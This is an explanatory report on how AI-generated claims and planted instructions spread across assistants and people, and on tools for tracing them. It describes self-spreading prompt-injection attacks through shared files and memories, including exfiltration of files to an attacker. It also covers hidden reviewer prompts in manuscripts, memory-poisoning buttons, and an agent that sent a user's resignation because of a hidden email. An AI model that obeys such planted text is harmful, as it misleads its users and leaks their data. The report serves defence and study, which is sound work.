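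Without the outside service, the attack spread much less. The researchers tested this version on one other model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in 30 of the worlds. On average, 21% of assistants acquired both the goal and the instructions for spreading it, compared with 32–73% for the four models in the main test. The attack reached a second assistant in 30% of runs and a third assistant in 12%.

Most of the loss came from infected assistants writing files without the attack's instructions, which they did for 32% of files at the first hop and about 65% at the second and third. The copies that survived were usually word for word. Because the model was also different, it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to the service. The researchers also put only modest effort into improving this version, so a determined attacker might do better.

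### What scripted users leave out

The researchers fixed every request and file exchange in advance, so no simulated user doubted a document or deleted an odd paragraph before sending it on. A real manager might well wonder why a maintenance schedule recommends a brand of coating. In one log, an assistant had added the attack in plain text below a summary of support tickets, where anyone who scrolled down would have seen it.

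The simulated rates are therefore probably too high for offices where people read what they send. It is unclear by how much, because people rarely noticed attacks in Li and colleagues' experiment with compromised agents. Real users could also spread an attack by pasting an infected paragraph into a file that their assistant would have left clean.

Existing tests with real people don't fill this gap. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira et al. (2026) gave six agents email accounts and persistent memory and let twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. The test revealed ten vulnerabilities and six examples of safe behaviour. Some of the researchers were looking for weaknesses, so they were not typical office workers.

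### When a message spreads but its content fades

An instruction to pass on an idea can survive after the idea itself is lost. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, August 2026) found this with agents that talked to each other directly. An agent with a planted belief tried to persuade a new agent to adopt the belief and pass it on. The researchers then wiped the conversation, so the new agent had only its saved files when it met the next one. They had used an AI system to write and refine the messages, keeping those that spread best.

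Over ten hops, some messages kept spreading at about the same rate while the beliefs they carried faded. A message about American dominance became one about the agents' dependence on a common type of computer system. Another lost its position on AI rights and kept only the idea of a "chain of minds". Agents mixed the messages with their default instructions to be helpful and reworded them to be more acceptable to themselves. This resembles the drift towards prior beliefs in Griffiths and Kalish's mathematical model, though the experiment didn't test that explanation.

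Messages kept their content better when they included an instruction to copy the text exactly. The outside service in *Share-Borne AI Virus* also preserved content by restoring the full text at each hop. Counting infected agents can exaggerate an attacker's success because a message may lose its content as it spreads. If the coating manufacturer's message reached fifty assistants only as a vague reminder to "maintain continuity", it would not help sell the coating.

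The messages also spread poorly when mixed with other material. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and tried to develop messages that would spread through its posts. Even when a post infected one agent, the message was too diluted in that agent's own posts to infect another. They found several attempts at this on the real Moltbook, but none was very successful. Agents with a task were also less likely to pass a message on, often because the task distracted them. Office assistants usually have a task, which may make them worse carriers than the idle agents in some of these tests.

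### Hidden instructions to peer reviewers

The best-documented real attempts to use a person to carry instructions to an AI assistant come from scientific peer review. An author hides an instruction in a manuscript, and a reviewer gives the manuscript to an AI assistant. The reviewer then submits the assistant's assessment to an editor as their own.

In July 2025, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv that contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers. Ten had instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three had a detailed outline of strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. The true number is probably higher, because Lin searched for known phrases and authors can remove the text before they publish.

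People spread the idea among themselves. Many of the instructions had identical wording, and one author told the Blog of the APA (2025) that the idea came from a post on X.

Some authors defended the hidden instructions as a trap for reviewers who broke rules against using AI. Lin rejects this defence because a real trap wouldn't need to benefit the author. It could, for example, make the AI review a completely different paper. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the organisers of ICML, a machine learning conference, compared the practice to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to accept one. They do allow hidden text meant only to detect AI-written reviews. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* reports that another conference, ICLR, now classes hidden instructions to AI reviewers as research misconduct.

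Some reviewers use AI even when the rules forbid it. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), ICML's organisers report rejecting 497 papers connected to 398 reviewers who had broken the conference's rules on AI use.

People have used hidden instructions in practice, and the known cases are a minimum count. The instructions can influence AI reviewers, but the effect depends on what the user asks for. In one experiment that Lin cites, hidden text raised average scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in Lin's own tests it made no difference when the user explicitly asked for criticism. Nobody has shown that hidden text changed a real decision, and Smithsonian Magazine cites a report in Nature that the impact is unclear.

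### Buttons and emails

A person can plant an instruction in their own assistant with one click. Some companies' websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that some of these requests also contain an instruction meant to be saved in the assistant's memory, such as to treat the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. If the coating manufacturer had such a button, the manager could click it in March and receive a biased recommendation in June.

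Microsoft identified more than 50 such requests from 31 companies in 14 industries. This count covers attempts and doesn't show how often an assistant's later advice changed. The companies also didn't need an instruction that copies itself, because a manager who acts on the assistant's recommendation will carry its effect to the director anyway.

An email could work in a similar way if hidden text made an assistant add a false warning to its summary, telling the user to call a number or reset a password. The user would then do something that the assistant had no permission to do. Tests have demonstrated parts of this route. Gizmodo describes an OpenAI test in which an agent drafting an out-of-office message found a hidden instruction in an email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. That agent acted by itself, but in Microsoft Research's network experiment, agents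 forwarded fake security alerts to their users. Neither test measured whether a person would follow the message. OpenAI says attachments, calendar invitations and shared documents could also carry hidden instructions.

### Users who post texts their chatbots wrote

Some people knowingly carry text from one chatbot to others. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay by Adele Lopez on the forum LessWrong, describes Reddit users who came to believe that their chatbot had "awakened" as a distinct persona. Many then posted what it wrote. Some posts were "seeds", short texts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Others were "spores", which contained enough information to restore a particular persona. Users also posted long manifestos, many explicitly intended to enter the training data of future models.

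These users know that an AI wrote the text, unlike the analyst who mistook an assistant's error for the inspectors' advice. They may still not realize what they are passing on if they misunderstand what the text is for.

Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts by hand and found that nearly all the cases involved ChatGPT, probably the model GPT-4o. The pattern was rare before 2025 and grew quickly that April. But the essay gives no count of cases, and a search of public posts misses anyone who kept such conversations private.

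It is also unclear how much the seeds contribute. When Lopez tried a few of them on a newer ChatGPT model, about half produced the right sort of persona. But Lopez did not compare them with ordinary requests, and suspects that almost any model will produce such a persona for a user who wants one.

The similarity of the texts is weak evidence that people copied them from each other. The texts often mention spirals, resonance and consciousness. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, several models used related themes as soon as the researchers asked them to write a self-spreading message, before any messages had been selected for success. Two users could therefore post similar manifestos without reading each other's, just as two analysts can get the same mistake from one assistant.

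Lopez calls the personas parasitic when they harm their users, for instance by reinforcing false beliefs, but thinks most of the spread is probably not deliberate on the AI's part. In the replies, one reader objected that the users' beliefs explain their behaviour better. Someone who thinks a chatbot is sentient and in trouble has an ordinary, generous reason to post its appeal. Another reader replied that the texts that spread best will contain such claims whether or not the claims are true.

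Both can be right, since a text may spread because it gives kind people a reason to share it. But the first reader's point matters for prediction, because only an account of why people share these texts can explain which ones will spread. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, likewise asks what the comparison with parasites predicts. None of this evidence shows that a model set out to spread itself.

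### Defences

The cycle is easiest to interrupt when an assistant saves something to memory. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested an existing classifier that checks memories for planted instructions. It flagged all 104 infected memories and none of 104 ordinary ones, but it also flagged all 24 memories that contained harmless instructions, such as a user's request to confirm the total before ordering. Asking the classifier instead whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user reduced these false alarms to 4 of 24, and the classifier still caught all 104 infected memories.

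The classifier was much worse at catching false claims that contained no instructions, flagging only one of five. A false claim such as "Inspectors recommended closure" would probably pass because it looks like an ordinary fact. Screening memory can therefore stop an attack from copying itself, but it does little to stop accidental errors.

Warning the assistant also helps. In *Mind Viruses*, adding a short paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions almost completely stopped infection, even when the researchers tried to develop new messages to overcome it. Some of the warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the message. Developers could also stop agents from rewriting their standing instructions. Agents that saved a message there infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that saved it in another file.

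Limits on outside connections would block the stronger version of the attack on shared files. An assistant could be allowed to contact only approved addresses, or be required to ask its user before sending a file anywhere new. These limits would also protect confidential documents, since at least 96% of infected assistants in the simulations sent the attacker a file. They would not stop the weaker version, which needs no outside connection. OpenAI also recommends limiting what agents can do, much as a company limits the refunds its support staff can give.

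Assistants could also show users when they reuse saved information and where it came from. Before finishing the maintenance schedule, the manager's assistant could point out that the paragraph on coatings came from a memory it had saved while reading a brochure. The manager would then have a specific reason to delete it. None of these experiments tested this, and users might overlook the notice unless it interrupted their work.

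Removing planted instructions is difficult because copies accumulate in both memories and files. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a test of attacks on agents' memory, counts separately how often an agent retrieves the original planted entry and how often it retrieves a copy in another entry. Deleting the original leaves the copies in place. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore recommends keeping a record of where copies went, so that corrections can follow the same paths. Without that record, the county could delete the brochure and clear the memory of the manager's assistant, but the schedule would still pass the instructions to the next assistant that read it.

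## Tracing a claim back to its source

If the county had a record of every copy, it could find the maintenance schedule and delete the planted paragraph. Software can keep such records and can also mark text so that someone can recognise it later. How well either method works depends on what the next person does with the text.

| Trace | Where it is | If someone pastes the text elsewhere | If someone retypes it word for word | If someone rewords it |
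|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed file label | In the file | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Data-flow label | Inside a system of AI agents | Lost outside the system | Lost | Lost |
| Watermark | In the choice of words | Kept | Kept | Weakened or lost |
| Marked copy | In a chosen phrase or detail | Kept | Kept | Kept only if the phrase or detail is |
| Provenance graph | In a separate record | Kept if somebody records the step | The same | The same |
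| Source reference | Beside the claim | Kept if the person copies it too | The same | Often dropped |

### Labels attached to files

The main standard for labelling files comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The software that makes a file writes a short statement of how it made it and calculates a *hash*, a code that changes if anyone alters the content. It then signs both with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the statement and whether the content has changed since. An editing program can add its own signed statement that refers to the earlier one, so the file carries a history.

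The signature says nothing about whether the content is true. A signed report that inspectors recommended closing the footbridge would pass every check.

The label is also easy to lose by accident. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that the company's assistant, Claude, attaches these labels to supported file types such as PNG and JPEG images, and that converting a file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can remove them. The European Union's voluntary code for AI companies, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), asks companies to preserve existing labels on files that their systems process and to prohibit users from deliberately removing them. But it also notes that plain text can't carry such a label. An analyst who copies a sentence from a signed document into an email leaves the label behind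 without breaking any rule.

### Labels that follow data between agents

A system of AI agents can keep better track, because a program handles every transfer. In the coating example, the program could tag the manufacturer's web page as untrusted when the retrieving agent opens it. Whatever an agent produces then inherits the tags of everything it used:

sources(output) = sources(input 1) ∪ sources(input 2) ∪ …

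The symbol ∪ means that the output's list combines the lists of all its inputs. The program checks the tags before any important action. For example, it might refuse to send an email to an address that came from an untrusted page unless the user approves.

Tags spread too widely because a language model reads all its input together. Once an agent has seen the manufacturer's page, everything it writes inherits the page's tag, including sentences that don't draw on the page. After a few steps nearly everything is tagged as untrusted, and the tag no longer helps people decide what to check.

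Two designs reduce this problem by keeping the model that plans the work away from outside text. In CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, one model turns the user's request into a short program before any outside text arrives. A second model, which has no tools, reads web pages and only fills in values such as a price or a test result. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks the source of each value. Microsoft's FIDES also tracks how confidential each piece of data is and can store untrusted text where the planning model doesn't see it.

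With such a design, a hidden line on the manufacturer's page can't add a step to the plan, but it can still make the reading model overrate the coating. The tag would at least show that the rating depended on the manufacturer's own page, a fact the manager in that example had no way to see.

Signatures between agents don't provide this protection. When Paul and Nandy tested signed messages without their other defences, attacks through documents and tools succeeded exactly as often as before, because the agent that had read the planted document could still sign its messages. In the experiment by Safin and colleagues, the validator judged the researcher agent's summary without knowing which source it came from. A tag on the summary could have identified the source, but they didn't test one.

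The tag is lost when the manager reads the report and writes a memo, because no program can tell which of the manager's sentences came from the manufacturer's page. A program could tag everything the manager writes that week, but people would soon ignore such a tag. The last practical chance to preserve the source is on the screen, for instance by having the software add "according to the manufacturer" whenever someone copies the ranking.

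European law doesn't fill this gap. The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the AI Act exempt messages between agents from the Act's marking rules if no person sees them. The final report needs a mark, but the mark only has to show that an AI was involved, not list the pages the agents read.

### Watermarks in the choice of words

A text *watermark* is a pattern in a model's word choices that only someone with a secret key can detect. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". The choice normally depends on a random number, but with a watermark it depends on the secret key and the few preceding words. The text contains no hidden characters, so a person who retypes it from a printout reproduces the watermark.

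Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. A simplified form shows how detection works. For each word, the model draws two candidates using its usual probabilities. A formula gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1, with equal chances, based on the key, the four preceding words and the candidate itself. The model uses the candidate with the higher score and breaks ties at random.

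In text written without the key, about half the words score 1. In marked text, whenever the two candidates are different words, the winner scores 1 three-quarters of the time, because it fails to do so only when both candidates score 0. If *n* is the number of words and *k* is the number that score 1, the test statistic is

*z* = (2*k* − *n*) / √*n*

In unmarked text *z* is usually close to 0, and the higher it is, the less likely it is to have arisen by chance.

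The table applies this to an invented 400-word summary in which the two candidates differ half the time. Editing a word removes its score and the scores of the next four words, because the formula for each word uses the four before it.

| What the detector receives | Expected *z* | How often unmarked text would score as high |
|---|---|---|
| The whole summary, pasted or retyped | 5.0 | 1 in 3.5 million |
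| The summary with every tenth word changed | 2.5 | 1 in 160 |
| One 40-word paragraph | 1.6 | 1 in 18 |
| That paragraph inside a 2,000-word report by a person | 0.2 | 2 in 5 |
| The summary with every word changed | 0 | 1 in 2 |

Real systems run several contests for each word, which provides more evidence from a short text, but the pattern is the same. Anthropic expects light editing to leave part of the watermark and a complete rewrite to remove it. It also warns that heavy editing, translation or mixing the text into other writing can make the watermark undetectable. Anthropic is describing its own product and gives no detection rates, but its statements agree with the arithmetic.

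Factual text carries less of the watermark because the model has less choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right next word is "Mathematica". Memos about inspections and fixtures contain many such words. Short claims, such as "Inspectors recommended closure", are also a problem because the European code requires watermarks only in text longer than 200 tokens (the word fragments that models process). That is about 150 words, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

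A watermark is also tied to wording, so it can't reliably show where a false claim came from. If the analyst puts the assistant's error into her own words, the error no longer carries a watermark. If she writes an accurate memo herself and asks Claude to translate it, the translation carries a watermark even though every claim in it is hers.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises this concern about press releases that people draft themselves and then clean up with Claude. Anthropic replies that proofreading changes too few words to leave much of a watermark. That is probably right for punctuation fixes, but a translation or a heavy edit would carry the watermark. If Claude produces the finished file, the file's label may also record Claude's involvement, even if Claude changed only a few words.

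A chain with two assistants is even more confusing. If a second assistant rewords the first one's summary, the new text carries the second company's watermark and little or nothing of the first's. Because each company has its own key, the watermark identifies the last AI that worded the text, and an investigator may blame that AI for an error it only repeated. Someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can also switch the watermark off.

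Few readers can run the test anyway. Anthropic currently offers its detector to groups such as regulators, police, journalists and researchers, and to some companies with legal duties to check their own output. The European code permits this restriction for plain text because the results are less reliable. Caution is reasonable, since a newspaper that treated any score above 2.5 as proof would wrongly flag about six of every thousand articles written by people. But the restriction means the transport director, who has to decide whether to close the bridge, probably can't check the memo.

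### Marked copies and the ICML reviewers

Spies use a simpler method, the *canary trap*. To find a leaker, they give each suspect a slightly different copy of a document. If a passage appears in public, its wording shows whose copy it came from.

The machine learning conference ICML adapted this method in 2026 to detect reviewers who used AI against the rules. One of its two policies banned any use of AI in reviewing, and the other allowed reviewers to use it to understand a paper or polish their review. The organisers applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said either policy would suit them.

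Agarwal and colleagues describe how the trap worked. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, picked two at random for each paper, and added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, telling an AI model to include both in its review. If a review contained both phrases, somebody had very probably given the PDF to a model and used its answer.

The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. Fifty-one of these reviewers had used it in more than half their reviews, and the organisers removed them from the pool. A person checked every case, partly to exclude reviewers who had noticed the hidden text and were reporting it. The chance of picking any particular pair of phrases was below one in ten billion, and the organisers calculated a 0.0001 probability that they had wrongly flagged even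 one review.

This is much stronger evidence than a detector's guess based on style. It shows that AI output entered a particular review, but not how much of the review the AI wrote, whether the reviewer also read the paper, or whether the review was any good. The organisers say they made no judgement about quality or intentions.

The count is certainly too low. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always, so some copied reviews must have escaped detection. The method was public for almost the whole review period, and a reviewer who knew about it could remove the instruction, delete the phrases or reword the answer. Agarwal and colleagues think they may have caught only the most careless users. The 1% also understates how common violations were among reviewers under the ban, because it is a share of all reviews, including those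 by people who were allowed to use AI.

The trap may work less well each year because it depends on a model following instructions hidden in a document, a weakness that AI companies are trying to remove. A model that ignores a manufacturer's instruction to praise its coating should also ignore a conference's instruction to include two odd phrases.

A mark in a fact might survive rewording better than a mark in a phrase. A county could send one contractor a repair estimate of $4.7 million and another the same estimate as $4.68 million. Both figures would be accurate, and sums of money usually survived in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, although somebody could still round the second figure up to $4.7 million. The method identifies only which copy a claim passed through, so the county has to mark the document before it knows anything will go wrong.

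### Records kept apart from the text

Rewording a text can't erase a record of its sources that is stored separately. PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, provides a common format for such records. It describes *entities* such as documents, *activities* such as writing a summary, the *agents* responsible for them, who may be people, organisations or programs, and the links between all three. In the footbridge case, the summary *was derived from* the inspection file, the memo *was derived from* the summary, and the memo *was attributed to* the analyst. These links form a *provenance graph*, which a reader can follow from the memo back to the inspection file.

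Such a graph is especially useful for exposing circular reporting. If analysts write three memos describing the bridge as dangerous, software can list everything each memo was derived from and look for overlaps. If the same AI summary is on all three lists, the director has one source rather than three and can weigh it accordingly. Neither a watermark nor a file label would reveal the shared source once the analysts had reworded the summary.

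The graph is only as complete as its entries, though. Software can record that the analyst opened the summary at ten o'clock, but only she can record that it gave her the idea for her third paragraph, and she may have forgotten.

A graph of whole documents can also be falsely reassuring. It would link the memo to the inspection file, which looks like good sourcing, even though the recommendation to close the bridge isn't in the file. The graph would reveal this only if it connected each claim to the passage that supports it. That is far more work, and few offices would do it for every memo.

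The European rules don't require any of this. The Commission says that AI companies need not keep a full history of where content came from and how it changed. The code only encourages them to record the system's name, the company and the time. It also allows companies to log their systems' output, with user control over what they log and how long they keep it. The analyst who closed the window without saving the summary could use such a log to check whether the sentence about closure came from the assistant.

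### Sourcing rules for analysts and lawyers

People can also keep a claim traceable by naming its source, and some professions require them to. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and separate information from their own assumptions and judgements. Directive 206 requires finished reports to cite their sources and describe them well enough for a reader to judge them. These rules address what went wrong with Curveball, whose claims reached policymakers without the early warning that they came from one unconfirmed source.

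Many intelligence and police services also grade their information. In the system NATO countries use, a letter from A to F rates the source's reliability and a number from 1 to 6 rates the claim's credibility. The two ratings are separate because a reliable source can be mistaken. F means that the source's reliability can't be judged, and 6 means that the claim's credibility can't be.

A grade is useful only if the analyst has identified the source correctly. An analyst who thinks the inspectors recommended closure, when the sentence came from an AI assistant's summary, would grade the inspectors, probably as an A. The best credibility grade, 1, is for claims that other sources have confirmed, so a claim could earn it by mistake if it appeared in two memos based on the same summary. Requiring analysts to cite the page of the file would help more here, because the analyst would look for the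 page and find that it didn't exist.

Some judges require lawyers to declare whether they used AI, and others require them to certify that a person has checked every citation. Two of the cases described earlier suggest that the second requirement is more useful. In the English claim against a Qatari bank, the client had used AI, so the solicitor could have truthfully declared that he hadn't, and the invented authorities would still have been in the documents. In Georgia, a declaration might have made the judge more careful, but looking up the cases would have shown whether they existed.

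Declarations of AI use still help readers see what to be careful about. The research conference ICLR requires authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and holds them responsible for the model's output. It rejects papers that use AI extensively without disclosing it.

### The European labelling rule and its exception

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can detect, which is why Anthropic introduced its watermark. Separately, under Article 50(4), organisations that use AI to generate or alter text must disclose this to readers if they publish the text to inform the public about matters of public interest. An AI-written summary of a council decision on a newspaper's website would need this disclosure, and so would a weather institute's AI-written storm warning.

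No label is necessary if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the Commission's guidelines, "review" means that somebody with relevant knowledge has examined the substance and, at a minimum, checked the facts. Correcting the spelling doesn't count, nor does a review by another AI system. If anyone uses AI to make a substantive change after the review, the exception no longer applies.

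There is a reasonable case for the exception. It rewards publishers who check what they publish, and it gives readers somebody to hold responsible if the text is wrong. For someone reading a storm forecast, a meteorologist's check matters more than who wrote it. Labeling every article that an AI had touched would do little to help readers judge which ones to distrust. It might also drive them away from careful work, since a researcher quoted in Uuk's newsletter points to evidence that engagement drops when people know an AI made something.

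People tend to follow wrong advice from an AI, and few participants in Li and colleagues' experiment noticed that their agent was compromised. A fact-check can find an invented football match, but it is much less likely to find a slant in a summary whose sentences are all true. When a trusted person's name replaces the AI's, the AI label disappears, and the public has less reason to be suspicious of a text that may be only slightly better than the AI's original.

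Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a proper review took place. Under the code, organisations outside the media must have a policy for reviewing text and must publish contact details for whoever is responsible, but they don't have to document the review of any individual text. A hurried editor could approve an article in a minute, and there might be no evidence of how carefully they checked it.

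On balance, the exception makes sense for the public label, but the lack of a required record is hard to justify. An organisation could publish without a label and still keep a short private note of which passages came from an AI and who checked them. The code allows such notes but doesn't require them. If a claim later proved false, an investigator could start from the note instead of relying on people's memories, as the inquiries into West Midlands Police had to.

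The exception also doesn't remove the separate duty to mark AI output. A newspaper article that needs no visible label may still contain a watermark if the editor kept most of the AI's wording. A researcher with access to the right detector could then learn that the wording came from an AI, which the article's readers aren't told.

The labelling duty covers only published text, which is the more important limit for chains inside institutions. The guidelines exclude professional correspondence, documents on an organisation's internal network, and a consultant's advice to a client on complying with the law. They also exclude a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it. The analyst's memo would therefore need no label, even if she had not checked it. A police report to a small advisory group would probably fall outside the duty too, even in a country where the Act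 applied. An organisation that later publishes such a text may not know that it contains anything to label.

Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) says this extra time was for machine-readable marking under Article 50(2), and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The marking duty has covered older systems for only a few days, so it is too early to know how well companies comply.

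The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) stated on 20 July that the transparency guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. The Commission's page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

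The code is voluntary. The European Commission and a board of member states have judged it adequate, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. The signatories don't include xAI, which makes Grok, or the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Companies that haven't signed must still comply with the law if they offer their systems in the EU, but they have to show in some other way that they do.

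### One chain, several tools

Suppose the footbridge is in an EU country and the false claim starts on a building firm's website. A research agent reads the website and the inspection file, then writes in a summary that inspectors recommended closure. An analyst paraphrases the summary in a memo. Her director closes the bridge and asks a second AI assistant to turn the memo into a public notice. A press officer corrects a typing error and publishes the notice, and a local newspaper repeats it.

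| Tool | Link it would expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signed file label | None, because the analyst read the summary on a screen and typed her memo | The whole chain |
| Data-flow label | From the firm's website to the summary | Everything after the analyst read the summary |
| Watermark | From the second assistant to the notice | The first assistant, where the claim entered the county |
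| Marked copy of the inspection file | From the file to whichever text repeats the mark | The firm's website, which the county couldn't mark |
| Provenance graph | From the summary to the memo, if the analyst recorded it | Which sentence is false, unless it links to passages |
| Page reference for every claim | From the summary to the memo | A slant made of true sentences |
| Article 50(4) | From the second assistant to the notice | The memo, because nobody published it |

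The watermark could mislead an investigator. It would show that an AI had worded the notice, so the second assistant would look responsible for a claim it took from the analyst's memo. The memo would correctly test as human writing.

Article 50(4) would have required a label on the notice, because correcting a typing error isn't a review. A proper review would have been more useful than the label, since it would have involved asking the inspectors. But either would have come after the director closed the bridge.

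Only the data-flow label and the page reference could have stopped the claim before then. The label would have shown the analyst that the summary drew on a building firm's website, if the screen displayed it and she noticed. With the page reference, she would have gone to the inspection file to find the recommendation. Checking the reference needs no new technology, but it takes time, and much of the summary's appeal was that she wouldn't have to open the file.

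## How to measure influence that spans several hops

To measure influence, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the AI output. A provenance record can show that an assistant's sentence reached the director, but not that the director would have decided differently without it. West Midlands Police might have recommended a ban even if nobody there had opened Copilot.

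### The quantity to measure

The *multi-hop effect* at a given hop is the difference in people's beliefs or decisions at that hop between chains in which the first reader saw the AI's output and matched chains in which the first reader did not:

multi-hop effect at hop *h* = average *Y*ₕ with the output − average *Y*ₕ without it

Here *Y*ₕ is whatever the researchers measure at hop *h*, such as 1 if a director closes the bridge and 0 if not. If 30% of directors close the bridge in chains that begin with a faulty summary, and 22% close it in the matched chains, the effect at hop two is 8 percentage points. The effect has to be an average because no director can make the same decision both with and without the summary in the chain.

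Researchers also have to decide what analysts in the matched chains receive. If they get only the inspection file, the difference between the chains measures the effect of using an assistant at all. If they get an accurate summary from the same assistant, the difference measures the effect of the error. The matched chains should also include the same number of people, because retelling changes a message even when it starts out correct.

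The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. When Hsu and colleagues compared chains of models that had seen planted comments with matching chains that had not, the order of the models made no difference to how much influence survived. When they instead compared each verdict with the one the same model had reached alone, the order did seem to matter (*p* = 0.001). Models in a chain alter each other's verdicts even without planted comments, and comparing with matching chains removes this effect.

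### What evaluators test now

Gausen's talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, about research at the UK AI Security Institute, uses a similar definition, in which an AI system influences people if it convinces them to do, believe or feel something they otherwise wouldn't have. Gausen describes five ways to test for this: checking whether a model refuses to manipulate people, letting it talk to simulated users, asking experts to provoke bad behaviour, studying logs of real conversations, and running randomised trials with people.

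The most common methods are refusal tests and simulated conversations, which researchers can repeat regularly. Gausen considers randomised trials the best method, because an argument that looks persuasive may not persuade anyone. The institute's trials have involved nearly 100,000 people, including 77,000 in one study of persuasion.

As Gausen describes them, all five methods measure effects only on the AI's direct user. They can't show whether the user repeats a claim, to how many people, or in what form. A change of opinion may not even predict what the user does next. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and their effects on behaviour. Similarly, in *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), AI agents that changed their stated views more readily did not reliably change their later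 behaviour more.

A test of one conversation could overestimate or underestimate what reaches the director, because analysts can leave out claims they believe and repeat claims they doubt.

### The closest existing experiments

Researchers have randomised AI output and measured game scores, learning and the length of written replies among people two or more hops away. Nobody appears to have done this with a factual claim or an opinion from a language model.

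The longest successful chain comes from a 2025 experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, which introduced a machine's strategy to populations of game players. The machines were game-playing programs, not language models. In the generation that could learn directly from them, players scored about 405 points more than those in all-human populations. Three hops later the advantage was 229 points, about 57% of the original.

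Two experiments have measured the second hop with language models. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), the AI's direct readers were reviewers for the ICLR conference. The researchers randomly selected about half of the reviews for AI feedback, which might ask a reviewer to make a vague criticism more specific. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see it. The feedback still affected authors, who wrote replies that were 6% longer on average to reviewers selected for feedback (855 words compared with 807).

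In *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), tutors read the AI's output directly. Students whose tutors had access to the AI helper were 4 percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic.

An AI's effect can therefore still be measured after it passes through a person. But a longer reply doesn't show that its author believes anything new, and the students may have benefited from better teaching rather than from any claim their tutors passed on. Song and colleagues came closer to measuring opinion by recording how chatbot users talked to a human partner, but they didn't report whether the partner's opinion changed. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's library chains, people read only the final version, so there was just one human hop.

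### A two-stage experiment

An experiment based on the footbridge example could fill this gap. Analysts would read an AI's output and write memos, and deciders would read only the memos.

1. The researchers write inspection files for twenty invented bridges and ask engineers to agree on the right decision for each. With only one bridge, the result might depend on some oddity of its file.
2. They randomly assign each analyst a bridge and a version of the AI's summary. One version is accurate, and another adds the false sentence "inspectors recommended closure". All analysts can open the file.
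3. Each analyst writes a memo without any other help from AI.
4. After handing it in, the analyst says whether the bridge should close. This shows whether analysts who passed on the false claim also believed it.
5. The researchers randomly assign the memos to deciders, who never see the summary.
6. Each decider closes the bridge, keeps it open or orders another inspection, gives a confidence rating from 0 to 100, and says who made each recommendation in the memo.

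The last question is included because a decider who credits the inspectors has mistaken the AI's error for the inspectors' own advice. To measure the third hop, the researchers could ask deciders to write instructions for district engineers, and randomise those too.

In step 3, the analysts' software should let them paste from the assigned summary but not from anywhere else. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting in their persuasion experiments to keep AI text out of the conversations. A complete ban would go too far here, because copying from a summary is one of the main ways claims spread.

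Further arms would show what is special about an AI source.

| What the analyst receives | What a comparison with the faulty AI summary shows |
|---|---|
| An accurate AI summary | The effect of the error |
| The file alone | The effect of having the faulty summary at all |
| The faulty AI summary, presented as a colleague's | Whether analysts treat a claim differently when they think a person made it |
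| A summary by a person with the same error | Whether the AI's wording makes the error travel further |
| The faulty AI summary, with a note on the memo that an AI wrote the source | Whether disclosure protects the decider |

The human-written summary should be as long as the AI's and contain the same facts. Otherwise the comparison might mostly measure the effect of length, which was large when AI competed with skilled debaters.

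The disclosure arm could follow the design in Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They randomly gave some participants a general warning before a conversation with a persuasive AI, and in one study gave others a warning that also explained that model's particular motives. A note on the memo could likewise disclose only that an AI wrote the summary, or add that the AI had read a building firm's website. The people making the decision might find the second version more useful because they would know what to check.

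### Clustering and spillover

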